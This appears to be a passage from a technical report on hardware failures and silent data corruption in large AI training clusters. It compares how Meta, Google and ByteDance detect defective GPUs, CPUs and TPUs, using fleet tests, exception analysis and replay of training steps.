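GPU replacement rates can differ between clusters at the same company. Meta replaced GPUs on its larger research cluster about three times as often as on its smaller one. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that jobs on the larger cluster worked the GPUs harder. Lockwood finds this unconvincing and asks whether the larger cluster was simply older.

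A few bad servers can also account for many failures. Kokolis and colleagues call them "lemon nodes" and identify each one by how many users' jobs had excluded it, how many different Xid errors it had logged, how many repair tickets it had, and how often jobs had failed on it. After Meta began removing such servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14 to 4 percent. The method needs access to job records and telemetry, but not to a model. Lockwood agrees that it is useful but doubts their claim that it can improve the completion rate of large jobs by more than 30 percent.

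### Finding the fault and restarting

Automation handled nearly all of the Llama 3 interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. But it was not always obvious which GPU had caused a stop. When an NVLink connection fails, a GPU may stall while reading or writing another GPU's memory, without returning a clear error code. Other GPUs then wait for it, and the whole job hangs.

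Meta modified NVIDIA's communication library so that the training software could read the library's internal state and end a stalled exchange after a time limit. A "flight recorder" in PyTorch, the software framework Meta used for training, kept a rolling record of every exchange between GPUs and how long it took. After a timeout, engineers could see which transfers had finished and which were still pending.

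Slow GPUs were harder to find because they still worked. One slow GPU could delay thousands of others, and the delay looked like slow communication. Meta's tools ranked the most suspicious exchanges between GPUs, and engineers usually found the slow GPU after checking a few of them. Training speed also varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day even without a fault, because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' voltage and clock frequency.

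These tools run inside the training software, so they require more than telemetry access. But the flight recorder stores timings, descriptions of the exchanges and the program's position in its code, which an engineer could study without seeing the weights.

Meta reports that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went to useful training. The losses were therefore below 130 hours, or less than 17 minutes for each of the 466 stops. Epoch AI models part of this cost with a formula:

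share of time lost = c ÷ t + g × λ × t ÷ 2

Here c is the time needed to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, g the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate of one GPU. The first term accounts for time spent saving checkpoints, and the second for time spent repeating lost work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. More frequent checkpoints increase the first term and reduce the second, and their sum is smallest when t = √(2c ÷ (g × λ)). For Llama 3, with about 2.5 seconds per checkpoint, Epoch AI calculates a best interval of four minutes and a loss of 2.1 percent. The formula leaves out the time spent finding the faulty machine and restarting the job. It also assumes that someone notices each failure immediately and that the last checkpoint is sound, and silent data corruption can violate both assumptions.

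### The Prometheus reserve

By October 2026, Meta was training its models on a far larger cluster. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a site in New Albany, Ohio, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs and a planned total of about one million. Training runs for Muse Wonder, one of Meta's newest models, averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000.

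These figures correspond to about 21 and 18.5 interruptions per million GPU-hours. The Llama 3 rate was 19.7, or 21.9 with planned stops included, so the rate per GPU has hardly changed in two years, although the hardware is new and much more tightly connected. Larger jobs are still interrupted more often: even at the improved rate of 18.5, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 32 minutes.

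More than 11 percent of the GPUs in Meta's Prometheus cluster have failed or stand idle at any given time, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Register. This share follows from the cluster's design. NVLink joins the GPUs in groups of 72, of which 64 work and eight are in reserve, so 11.1 percent (8 ÷ 72) would be idle even if no GPU had ever failed.

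ServerNews does not report how many of the reserve GPUs have failed, but its interruption rate allows a rough estimate. It reports about 11 interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, or 57 per million GPU-hours. If every interruption disabled one GPU and each repair took a week, about 1 percent of the GPUs would be out of service at any time. On those assumptions, most of the reserve is healthy. Slower repairs, or failures that interrupt no job, would increase the failed share.

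The figure of 11 a day is uncertain. Meta's rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours would mean only about four a day for 8,000 GPUs, so the higher number may come from an earlier period or include other kinds of stops. Both figures are far below the roughly 1,000 a day that ServerNews reports for the cluster's first phase, and Meta aims to reach two a day.

Epoch AI calculated that a much smaller reserve would be enough, with a million-GPU cluster needing only 480 spare servers, less than 0.4 percent of the total, if replacing a failed server took a day. But that calculation assumes any spare server can replace any failed one. In Prometheus, one failed GPU could interrupt training across its whole NVLink group, so Meta keeps spares inside each group. The job still stops when a GPU fails, but it can resume sooner. The spares don't help with a GPU that silently returns wrong numbers,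 because it stays among the 64 active ones until someone identifies it.

The larger groups also have more connections that can fail. According to ServerNews, Prometheus has more than 600,000 of them, and even a slight loss of signal quality makes NVLink repeatedly re-establish its connections. Meta now monitors the links continuously through telemetry and stress-tests the systems before they enter service, so it can find weak connections before a training job depends on them.

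## Meta's tests for silent errors across its fleet

Much of what engineers know about finding chips that silently return wrong numbers comes from server processors (CPUs). In a case Meta published in 2021, an application was decompressing files with Spark, a system that spreads data processing over many machines. Some files never reached the output database, although no machine had reported an error.

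*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a Meta application that calculated each file's size before decompressing it. For some files it wrongly calculated a size of zero, so it treated them as empty and skipped them. Engineers reproduced the failure on one machine, then reduced the work to a single thread and found that the failure occurred only on core 59 of the processor. On that core, 1.1 to the power 53 came out as 0 instead of 156.24. Other inputs gave more plausible wrong answers, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1 to the power 107. The team eventually reduced the failing program from 430,000 lines of assembly code to 60.

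Those 60 lines test for one defect, and detecting others requires different inputs or conditions. A defective processor might correctly return 15 for 3 × 5 but return 10 for 3 × 4. Dixit and colleagues ran one calculation on the same device every day, and the calculation first failed after six months.

Meta therefore keeps testing machines after they enter service. It uses three methods on both AI and non-AI machines. These include machines that serve models, where wrong outputs can reach thousands of users.

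### Fleetscanner

Meta regularly has to take servers out of service for repairs, firmware upgrades or a new operating system, and its tool Fleetscanner uses this downtime to test them. Each test gives the processor known inputs and compares the results with stored correct answers. Fleetscanner picks tests that suit the machine and the time available. Any machine that fails goes to a quarantine pool, where engineers investigate it and refine the tests.

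Meta (2022) reported running 68 million of these tests over about three years, using 4 billion seconds of machine time in total. That averages 59 seconds per test and is equivalent to keeping about 42 servers out of service the whole time. This is a small number for such a large fleet, but the tests also lengthen most maintenance work.

Fleetscanner's main weakness is the long gap between tests. In 2022, it tested each machine about once every 180 days. By July 2025, according to Meta, it covered the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A chip that becomes defective at a random moment would still run for three or four weeks, on average, before its next test. The 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier could fit between two tests.

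### Ripple

Ripple tests machines while they do their normal work. Its tests last milliseconds to seconds, and it can cover the fleet in days. Engineers choose which cores to test and how often, and they reduce testing when the main workload needs more of the machine.

The tests slow workloads slightly, an effect Dixit and colleagues call a "footprint tax". They measured it for each type of workload by comparing runs with and without the tests, and aimed to keep it below a set limit. Meta considers the slowdown negligible.

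In 2022, Ripple ran about 2.5 billion tests a month. Meta's table lists their total time as 100 million seconds a month, or 40 milliseconds per test, although the accompanying text seems to give 100 million seconds as the total since Ripple's launch. The monthly figure fits better with Meta's claim that Ripple's tests are 1,000 times shorter than Fleetscanner's. If the monthly figure is right, the two methods used about the same amount of testing time, since Fleetscanner averaged about 110 million seconds a month.

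Fleetscanner and Ripple both found about 70 percent of the defects, which took Ripple 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Only Fleetscanner found another 23 percent, and only Ripple found the remaining 7 percent, bringing their totals to 93 percent for Fleetscanner and 77 percent for Ripple.

*Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), which Meta engineers co-wrote, gives the same two percentages. It cites the 2022 work, so this is probably not independent confirmation. It adds that Fleetscanner targets about 30 families of defects and Ripple about five. Neither percentage measures recall, because nobody knows how many defective processors both methods missed.

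Short tests can easily miss a defect that causes errors only occasionally. If a defect produces f errors per minute while a suitable test is running, and errors occur at random, a test lasting t minutes has this chance of catching it:

chance = 1 − e^(−f × t)

If a defect causes an average of one error per minute, a one-minute test has a 63 percent chance of catching it and a 40-millisecond test has a 0.07 percent chance. Some defects cause errors much less often. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports rates from 0.01 to hundreds of errors per minute on defective processors at Alibaba. At 0.01 errors per minute, the one-minute test has a 1 percent chance and the short test about one in 150,000, so Ripple depends on running a very large number of tests.

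Ripple may be better than Fleetscanner at finding defects that appear only when a chip is hot, because it tests chips that are already busy. Fleetscanner may miss these defects if a drained server has cooled down. On one of Alibaba's processors, a test failed only above 59°C, and the chip idled at about 45°C. On another, a test failed only if a more demanding test had heated the chip first.

### Hardware Sentinel

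Defective chips often cause crashes as well as wrong answers. Chatzopoulos and colleagues report that crashes are at least two to three times as frequent as silent data corruption in Meta's fleet. Hardware Sentinel therefore analyzes exceptions, the events that occur when a program attempts something invalid, as the operating system's kernel handles them. If exceptions concentrate on one processor core, it flags that core as a likely source of silent errors. It runs no tests and takes no machine out of service.

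Google uses a similar method, and Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, give an example of its rule. A core becomes a suspect if, within 30 days:

- the machine's kernel has crashed at least five times on it,
- at least 80 percent of the machine's kernel crashes were on it, and
- the crashes occurred in at least three different functions of the kernel.

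If a server crashes six times in a month, and five of those crashes occur on core 12 in four different functions, core 12 is a suspect. If all five had occurred in the same function, a software bug would be more likely. Google tested the suspect cores further and confirmed that more than 70 percent caused silent data corruption. Fewer than 10 percent were false alarms, and the rest remained unclear.

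Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms testing by 41 percent. Meta doesn't say whether this refers to the number of defective machines found, so readers can't convert the figure into a share of all defects.

On one widely used server platform, Google found 49 percent of the defective machines by investigating crashes, hangs and other suspicious events. Tests before deployment found 12 percent, later tests 29 percent, and checks in users' software 10 percent. These figures include defective machines that did not corrupt data silently.

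Hardware Sentinel can only find defects that cause exceptions. When Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated about 225,000 defective CPUs, faults in integer adders usually crashed the program, because programs use these adders to calculate memory addresses. Faults in floating-point and vector units were much more likely to corrupt the result without a crash. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts Hardware Sentinel's coverage on ByteDance's GPUs at only 17.5 percent, perhaps partly because AI training relies heavily on floating-point arithmetic.

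| | Fleetscanner | Ripple | Hardware Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Tests during maintenance | Short tests beside live work | Analysis of exceptions |
| Time to cover the fleet | 45 to 60 days | About a week | No test cycle |
| Share of the defects that Fleetscanner and Ripple found | 93% | 77% | Not published |
| Main cost | Longer maintenance | Slight slowdown | Collecting and analyzing records |
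| Access | Host access to a drained server | Host access to a live server | Exception records |

### One defective device per thousand

Meta's estimate of about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices comes from CPUs. In 2021, Meta reported finding hundreds of defective CPUs across hundreds of thousands of machines after more than 18 months of monitoring. Dixit and colleagues cited that publication when they used the one-in-a-thousand figure in 2022. Meta's 2025 account repeats the figure but links it to the growing density of AI chips.

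Those round numbers fit a wide range of defect rates. For example, 200 defective CPUs among 900,000 machines would be about 0.2 per thousand machines, while 900 among 200,000 would be 4.5 per thousand. Meta keeps its exact rates confidential, and its 2025 account includes no separate count for GPUs.

The figure measures how many devices are defective, not how often they make errors. Chatzopoulos and colleagues count a device as faulty after a single corruption, and Meta then removes it from the fleet. A chip that has failed once therefore counts the same as one that fails every minute.

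Meta also gives no time period for the figure, so it is hard to apply to a training run. One per thousand would mean about 16 defective GPUs among the 16,384 used for Llama 3. But if those defects appeared evenly over 18 months, the rate would be 0.08 newly defective devices per million device-hours, and only one or two would have appeared during the 54 days.

Meta contrasts its figure with a rate of one fault per million devices for soft errors, which are random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. Meta's figure is a thousand times as high, but it describes a fault that behaves differently. A soft error can hit a healthy chip once and never recur, while a defective chip can keep producing errors until someone removes it. The one-in-a-million rate was also an assumption in earlier fault models, according to Dixit and colleagues.

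### How Alibaba and Google compare

Alibaba's count is more precise. Wang and colleagues tested over one million processors over 32 months and found 361 defective ones per million. The manufacturer confirmed every defective processor in the study. Meta's figure is 2.8 times as high, but the two companies may have counted at different stages of a processor's life:

| When Alibaba found the defect | Defective processors per million |
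|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 78 |
| After arrival at the data center | 18 |
| After installation of the operating system | 231 |
| Regular tests in production | 35 |

About 90 percent of Alibaba's defective processors therefore never entered production. If Meta's figure mainly covers machines already in use, it should be compared with Alibaba's 35 per million, which makes the gap far larger. But Fleetscanner also tests machines while staff prepare them for new work, so Meta's figure probably includes some defects of the kind Alibaba found at installation.

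The mix of chips could also account for much of the difference. Alibaba's rates ranged from 8 to 929 per million across nine processor designs, and rates for newer designs were not consistently lower. The measured rate also depends on the tests. In one production environment with tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of Alibaba's 633 test programs found no defects. Its engineers also knew of defective processors that the tests had missed, so the true rate is probably above 361 per million.

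Google's data show a rate of the same order of magnitude as Meta's. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption, whatever the type of chip. The rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms, and they consider these figures a lower bound because the tests are not thorough enough.

Meta also measured how often defective AI accelerators made errors in training. The median was 916 wrong outputs per million chip-hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. At that rate, sixteen defective chips would produce a wrong output about every three days. Llama 3 training had one interruption from suspected silent corruption every nine days. These figures are consistent with some errors never stopping the job, but the comparison is rough because the hardware differed and a few much worse chips could account for most of the errors.

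### Checks before a training job

A server's last Fleetscanner test may be weeks old when a training job begins. Meta therefore also runs "pre-flight" checks on the servers that its scheduler has chosen for the job. Rabinovitsj, in *Resilient AI*, a presentation by a Meta vice president, lists them:

1. Check that the right number of GPUs is visible on each server.
2. Attempt quick repairs, such as resetting a device.
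3. Replace faulty devices and mark them for maintenance.
4. Run a basic communication test.
5. Run a simple training test that is known to work.

Of these, the training test is the most likely to expose silent corruption. In this test, which Meta calls deterministic training, engineers run a known-good model for a few steps and check for NaNs and abnormal gradients. Like DCGM's tests, it can miss a defect that appears only with particular data.

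If NaNs appear later, Meta can search for the source by "reductive triage". Engineers repeat short training runs on smaller and smaller groups of servers until they find a small group that still produces NaNs. They then quarantine the faulty server and resume the job from a checkpoint with replacements. Repeated halving would narrow 2,048 servers to one in 11 rounds, but only if the fault shows up each time. A fault that appears in 90 percent of runs has a 31 percent chance of appearing in all 11 rounds. Meta can also save checkpoints more often, which helps engineers isolate the faulty server sooner.

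### The access each method needs

Fleetscanner needs host access but no model data. Because it runs on drained servers, an owner could remove the weights before the tests begin.

Ripple is harder to separate from the model. Its tests don't use the model's weights, but they run alongside it on the same server, and staff need host access to install them. Engineers must also know how heavily each workload uses the machine so they can limit the slowdown.

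Hardware Sentinel requires records of which core an exception occurred on and what the software was doing. These records are more detailed than ordinary telemetry, and software with host access has to collect them. Analysts could study them elsewhere without seeing the model, as long as the records contain no copies of its memory.

The pre-flight checks require host access to reset devices, but the training test can use a harmless test model. Reductive triage requires access to the workload if the fault appears only with the real model and data.

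Chip makers often lack that access when they investigate a returned chip. Google sends fewer than 10 percent of its detected defective chips back for detailed analysis, and the manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of those. Some of those chips may have been healthy, but Mitra and colleagues also note that manufacturers often can't run full workloads in their own test environments, for logistical, technical and legal reasons. Operators also need better access to consistent diagnostic tools, according to Rabinovitsj.

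## Google's replayed training steps

Google designs its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), trains its own models on them and runs the data centers that house them, so its engineers can investigate a TPU that returns a wrong number without a chip maker's help or a customer's permission. But they first studied silent errors on CPUs, where they have much less control.

### Mercurial cores

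*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) calls processor cores "mercurial" if they pass the manufacturer's tests but later make occasional computing errors. Google found a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Three per 5,000 machines, for example, would be 600 per million machines, broadly in line with Google's later estimate of about 1,000 defective chips per million.

Often the only symptom was a wrong result. One core made mistakes when it encrypted data and reversed them when it decrypted that data. A test that did both on the same core would pass, but no other core could decrypt the data correctly.

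Whether a mercurial core made an error could depend on the data, clock frequency and temperature. A circuit has to finish each operation before the next tick of the chip's clock, and a higher frequency leaves it less time. A defect can slow one path through the circuit without breaking it. Temperature and voltage change how fast the transistors switch, and the data determine whether the calculation uses the slow path. Lowering the frequency sometimes made errors more common, partly because processors tend to lower the voltage at the same time. Small changes to a program could also make a core much more or less reliable.

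More recent work shows how hard these errors are to reproduce. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 suspect or confirmed defective servers from Google's fleet of several million. They modified ordinary programs to run an instruction twice and compare the results. The tests exposed 100 defective servers, and the added checks found 39 percent more of them than the programs' own checks of their final output. Only one server failed when the test was a single instruction, while the others failed only on longer sequences, in some cases a whole program. This is a good reason to look for errors during real work, as Google does when it trains models on TPUs.

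### An event every week or two

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPU pods of 4,096 chips each, spread across several data centers. *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's paper on these models, estimates that silent data corruption would affect training at this scale "every week or two", but does not include a count of actual events.

Google used deterministic replay to isolate wrong computations and scanned idle machines for silent errors. Scanning idle machines doesn't slow training, but it can't test a chip that is busy with a long training job. Google also kept spare "cubes", racks of 64 chips each, ready to take over. Switches with tiny movable mirrors redirect the light signals between cubes, so a spare can replace a faulty cube in about ten seconds.

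Google kept copies of the model in the memory of several groups of chips and recovered from an intact copy after an ordinary failure. This helped raise goodput, the share of time spent computing useful new steps, from 85 to 97 percent. Keeping copies is less useful against silent corruption, which can reach every copy.

Google also tests TPUs before each job. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that runs a small sample workload and compares hardware readings with set limits. If a machine fails the check, the scheduler moves the job to other cubes. Like Meta's training test, this check can miss intermittent errors.

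### How Gemini 2.5 replayed suspicious steps

On earlier large training runs, Google could need many hours to find a machine with silent errors. The job stopped while engineers looked for the fault, and they then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also by the Gemini Team, describes a faster method:

1. The training system monitors metrics from the run for suspicious values.
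2. If a step looks suspicious, the system immediately repeats it with deterministic replay.
3. The system compares checksums, short values calculated from each chip's intermediate results, to find where the corruption began.
4. The job continues without the faulty chip.

Google could now identify a chip within a few minutes of its first intermittent errors.

The system replayed about 0.25 percent of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and 6 percent of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. At those rates, a run of 100,000 steps would have 250 replays, of which 15 would reveal corruption and 235 would be false alarms. Overall, replays revealed corruption in about one step in 6,700.

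Many false alarms are acceptable because each requires little more than repeating one step. Unusual training data might trigger one by causing a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. If the replay gives exactly the same numbers, the hardware is probably fine.

Repeating every step would add 400 times as much computation as repeating 0.25 percent of them. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk about TPUs, Jouppi (2025) gives an example of checking every calculation: Tandem's NonStop computers, which duplicated all computation and storage. Jouppi also argues that an outright failure is better than silent corruption, because after a failure operators know to restart from a checkpoint.

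Removing a chip had also become less disruptive. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, but the system continued with the remaining groups of chips at about 97 percent of its normal speed. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the whole job had to wait for a replacement.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the run's goodput as 93 percent and compares it with 97 percent for the first Gemini. The TPUs were computing for 93.4 percent of the run, but about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks made while debugging the model, so new steps took up only about 89 percent of the time. That would be the fairer figure to compare, because the first Gemini paper's definition of goodput counts only new steps.

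### Errors that a replay can miss

The one-in-6,700 figure is a minimum, because the system replays only steps that look suspicious. Google does not specify which metrics it uses or how far they must deviate to trigger a replay. Glenn Lockwood similarly pointed out in his note *silent data corruption* that Google had not explained in the first Gemini paper whether it detected all corruption or only errors in the high-order bits, which change a number most.

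How much a flipped bit changes a number depends on which bit it is. TPUs multiply numbers in the 16-bit BF16 format, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's scale) and seven for the fraction. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would almost certainly disrupt training. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, the value becomes 0.5039, which probably wouldn't trigger a replay.

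A replay may also miss an error that the chip repeats exactly. If a defective chip always returns 10 for 3 × 4, replaying the step on the same chip would produce the same checksum, and the system would treat the step as a false alarm. Running the replay on a different chip would reveal the error, but *Gemini 2.5* does not specify which chips run the replays.

Vavelidou and colleagues argue that the defects most likely to escape factory tests are inconsistent, meaning that the same instruction with the same inputs can give different results. If TPU defects behave the same way, replay is well suited to finding them. But the study's added checks can't detect errors that recur identically on every run, so its results don't show how common those errors are.

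### Tests built into the Ironwood chip

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, introduced in 2025, has two hardware features for finding silent errors. Jouppi and colleagues describe both.

The matrix multiply unit, which does the chip's main computation, contains a self-test circuit. The circuit runs test patterns in the factory and during the first stress tests in the data center to catch defective chips before they enter service. It also runs during operation to find chips that have become defective since.

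A separate replay unit checks the vector unit, which handles calculations other than matrix multiplication. Each TPU instruction has slots for several operations, and some slots stay empty. The replay unit picks operations at random and repeats them in the empty slots. The vector unit has parallel lanes, and the replay unit repeats work from an odd-numbered lane on an even-numbered one. If lane 5 returns 10 for 3 × 4 and lane 4 returns 12, the chip has a fault. Because the repeat runs on a different lane, it can reveal the fault even if lane 5 makes the same mistake every time.

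The replay unit doesn't slow the program or change its results, and it uses very little extra power. Google has deployed it across its production fleet, where it has repeatedly found defective chips that all other screening missed. Jouppi and colleagues don't report how many defective chips the other screening missed.

The replay unit checks only a sample of operations, so it can miss a rare error. It also does not cover the matrix multiply unit. A defect there is detected only if the self-test's patterns expose it or it disturbs the training metrics enough to trigger a replay.

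### What Google gains by controlling the chip, model and fleet

Google can build tests into its TPUs because it designs them, but it can't do this with CPUs from other companies. Vavelidou and colleagues note that even the largest data center operators don't have access to CPU makers' detailed hardware specifications, so they can't measure how much of a chip their tests exercise.

Google also designed its training systems to give repeatable results. Jouppi and colleagues list strict repeatability as a requirement that helps with testing and finding failures. Meta, by contrast, has to turn off some GPU optimizations for its deterministic tests.

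Because Google owns the model, it can replay the exact step that looked wrong, with the real weights and data. A single program controls the whole training job and can run code on every TPU worker to monitor metrics and trace silent errors. An owner worried about weight theft would want to guard such extensive access closely. The replay unit in Ironwood could need much less access, since a report that two lanes produced different results would reveal almost nothing about the model.

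Google can take a suspect chip out of service more easily because it controls its fleet. According to *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026), Google expects at least 130 of the 144 cubes in an Ironwood pod to be fully working for 95 percent of the month. The other 14 cubes are 9.7 percent of the pod, close to the 11.1 percent Meta keeps in reserve in Prometheus. But Meta's spares serve only their own group of 72 GPUs, while Google can replace a cube with any other healthy one. Google can also run smaller jobs on the cubes a large training run doesn't need.

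These advantages are smaller when a cloud customer owns the model. Google tells its cloud customers that it regularly screens its fleet for silent errors and that many of its services use software checksums to protect data. Google would still need a customer's cooperation to replay a step from that customer's training job.

### Why the papers don't give a comparable rate

*Gemini 2.5* gives the share of steps with real corruption. To convert this into events per million chip-hours, a reader would also need the length of a step and the number of chips:

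rate = 0.00015 × 3,600 ÷ (seconds per step × number of chips) × 1,000,000

Google published neither number. It reports only that the run used "multiple" pods of 8,960 chips each. The table uses assumed values for both to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Assumed size of the run | Rate with 5-second steps | Rate with 20-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pods (17,920 chips) | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 pods (71,680 chips) | 1.5 | 0.38 |

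Llama 3 training had 0.28 interruptions per million GPU-hours from suspected silent corruption. On these assumptions, Google's rate could be slightly higher or about 20 times as high. Even if we had the missing numbers, the comparison would be imperfect, because Meta counted interruptions and Google counted corrupt steps.

The estimate for the first Gemini has the same problem. An event every week or two would be a rate of 0.36 to 0.73 per million chip-hours on two pods, but only 0.05 to 0.09 on 16 pods.

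It is also unclear whether silent errors became more common between the two models. If each step took 20 seconds, the Gemini 2.5 run would have had a corrupt step about every 37 hours, compared with every week or two for the earlier model. But more chips or better detection could explain the increase.

Google also does not report how many different chips caused the corruption. Because it removed faulty chips quickly, that number may be close to the number of corrupt steps. In Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, by contrast, seven servers caused 37 interruptions.

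At least some of this secrecy is deliberate. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) obscures the axes of a chart about Google's TPU fleet for confidentiality. Other companies are also reluctant to publish such figures. In 2025, Chatzopoulos and colleagues wrote that no public data existed on how often silent corruption affects programs in large fleets, although several operators had published what share of chips were defective.

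## ByteDance's defective GPUs and diagnosis by replay

Like Google, ByteDance controls its servers and language models, but it trains on NVIDIA GPUs, so it can't build tests into the chips. Its engineers instead look for defective GPUs by repeating the training work that went wrong. In July 2026 they published what they believe is the first large study of GPUs that silently corrupted language model training.

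### Removing machines before finding the fault

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that keeps the company's training jobs running. Over three months, 778,135 jobs had 55,365 incidents. The largest group, 19,968, were errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. Another 9,582 were deliberate restarts by engineers to change code or data, and 5,506 were jobs that hung. NaN values, a common sign of silent data corruption, accounted for 148 incidents, or 0.3 percent.

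The same symptom could have different causes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced three of four NaN incidents to the infrastructure and one to the user's code. The infrastructure also caused 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses, which NVIDIA's driver reports as Xid 31. On Delta, nearly all such errors looked like programming mistakes. ByteDance's "infrastructure" includes system software as well as hardware, but the figures are still a reason not to dismiss these errors as bugs in the user's code.

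ByteRobust removes suspect machines quickly, even if that means removing some healthy ones. It checks every few seconds for problems such as a missing GPU, and if the signal is clear, it replaces the machine at once. Otherwise it stops the job and runs NVIDIA's EUD and communication tests. If every machine passes, it restarts the job unchanged. If the failure returns, it undoes recent code changes.

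A hung job gives no error message, so ByteRobust compares what each process was doing when the job stopped. Most processes are waiting at the same point. If a few are somewhere else, ByteRobust removes the whole pipeline group that contains them. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, that group has eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept removing healthy machines because thousands of GPUs would otherwise stand idle during the search for the faulty ones. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines, and several days of stress tests later showed that two had defective cores.

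For faults that survive all these steps, ByteRobust replays a shortened version of the job on small groups of machines. Take 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. Divide them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and replay the job on each group. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails.
2. Regroup them by the remainder after division by six and replay again. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.
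3. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so remove it.

This takes two rounds however many machines there are, but the fault must show up each time, as in Meta's reductive triage. The method also assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. Across 19 large jobs, 1.23 percent of failures needed such a replay, while immediate removal of machines resolved 32.5 percent and a simple restart resolved 22.7 percent. One silent error took more than eight hours of offline stress testing to trace.

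On a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust resolved 155 failures in a three-month job and 94 in a one-month job, not counting planned changes. If each job used every GPU throughout, the rates were about 7.5 and 13.6 failures per million GPU-hours. Llama 3 training had 19.7 interruptions per million GPU-hours, but ByteDance's counts leave out failures that went away after a simple restart.

### How 23 defective GPUs came to light

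Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption from ByteDance's clusters. Ten failed offline tests in which engineers ran production workloads and checked the results. The other 13 first disrupted live training. Some crashed the job, while others produced NaNs or a model that learned less well than expected. The study doesn't report the size of the fleet or its hours of use, so readers can't calculate a rate from the 23 cases.

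Engineers usually suspected the software first and could spend days or weeks looking for a bug that didn't exist. One crash occurred in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a small piece of text) to one of several specialized parts called experts. The software counts the tokens for each expert, reserves memory for them, and sorts them into place in a step called a scatter.

Suppose four tokens should go to experts 0, 1, 0 and 1. The software reserves two places for each expert. If a defective GPU marks the last token for expert 0 instead of expert 1, three tokens arrive for two places. The program stops with a "shape mismatch" error that points to a correct line of code. Zheng and colleagues place the original error in the token count in their text but in the scatter step in their code excerpt. An error in either step would make the two disagree. In a similar case, a GPU miscalculated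 a remainder and produced a token number outside the model's vocabulary. The program crashed when it tried to look up that token.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the same scatter fault. A one-bit error sent a token to the wrong group of experts, and the mismatch appeared about 30 operations later. Engineers needed 14 days to find the cause by hand. The paper puts the time at 30 minutes with ByteDance's tool for comparing two training runs bit by bit, with most of that time spent confirming that the hardware was at fault.

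Another GPU caused loss spikes. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 went smoothly. The loss spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at completely different steps from before. An ordinary bug would tend to cause failures at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, stopped training and confirmed a defective GPU offline.

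The shifting spikes were a good reason to test the hardware, but software could also have caused them, so only the offline test could show whether the hardware was at fault. Another anomaly also shifted, appearing at step 3,081 in one run and around step 1,535 in another. Zhou and colleagues traced it to a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first.

### Most faults appeared after deployment

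ByteDance found 25 percent of the defective GPUs during tests before deployment. Another 25 percent produced their first known error within two months of entering service, 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent at around a year. These shares would fit the 40 GPUs that ByteDance later found with its replay system, as 10, 10, 4 and 16, but they can't describe exactly 23 GPUs, since a quarter of 23 is not a whole number.

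A single test at the factory or in the data center would have missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Alibaba, by contrast, found about 90 percent of its defective CPUs before they entered production.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the late faults to aging. According to the chip vendor's analysis, long periods of intensive computation gradually change the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors. Error rates tended to rise once a GPU had begun to fail, which fits this explanation.

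But the dates show when engineers first saw an error, and a GPU that errs very rarely could be defective from the start and go unnoticed for a year. The study also doesn't report how many GPUs had reached each age. If most of the fleet was about a year old when ByteDance began looking harder, engineers would find many faults at that age even if aging didn't cause them.

### Which calculations failed

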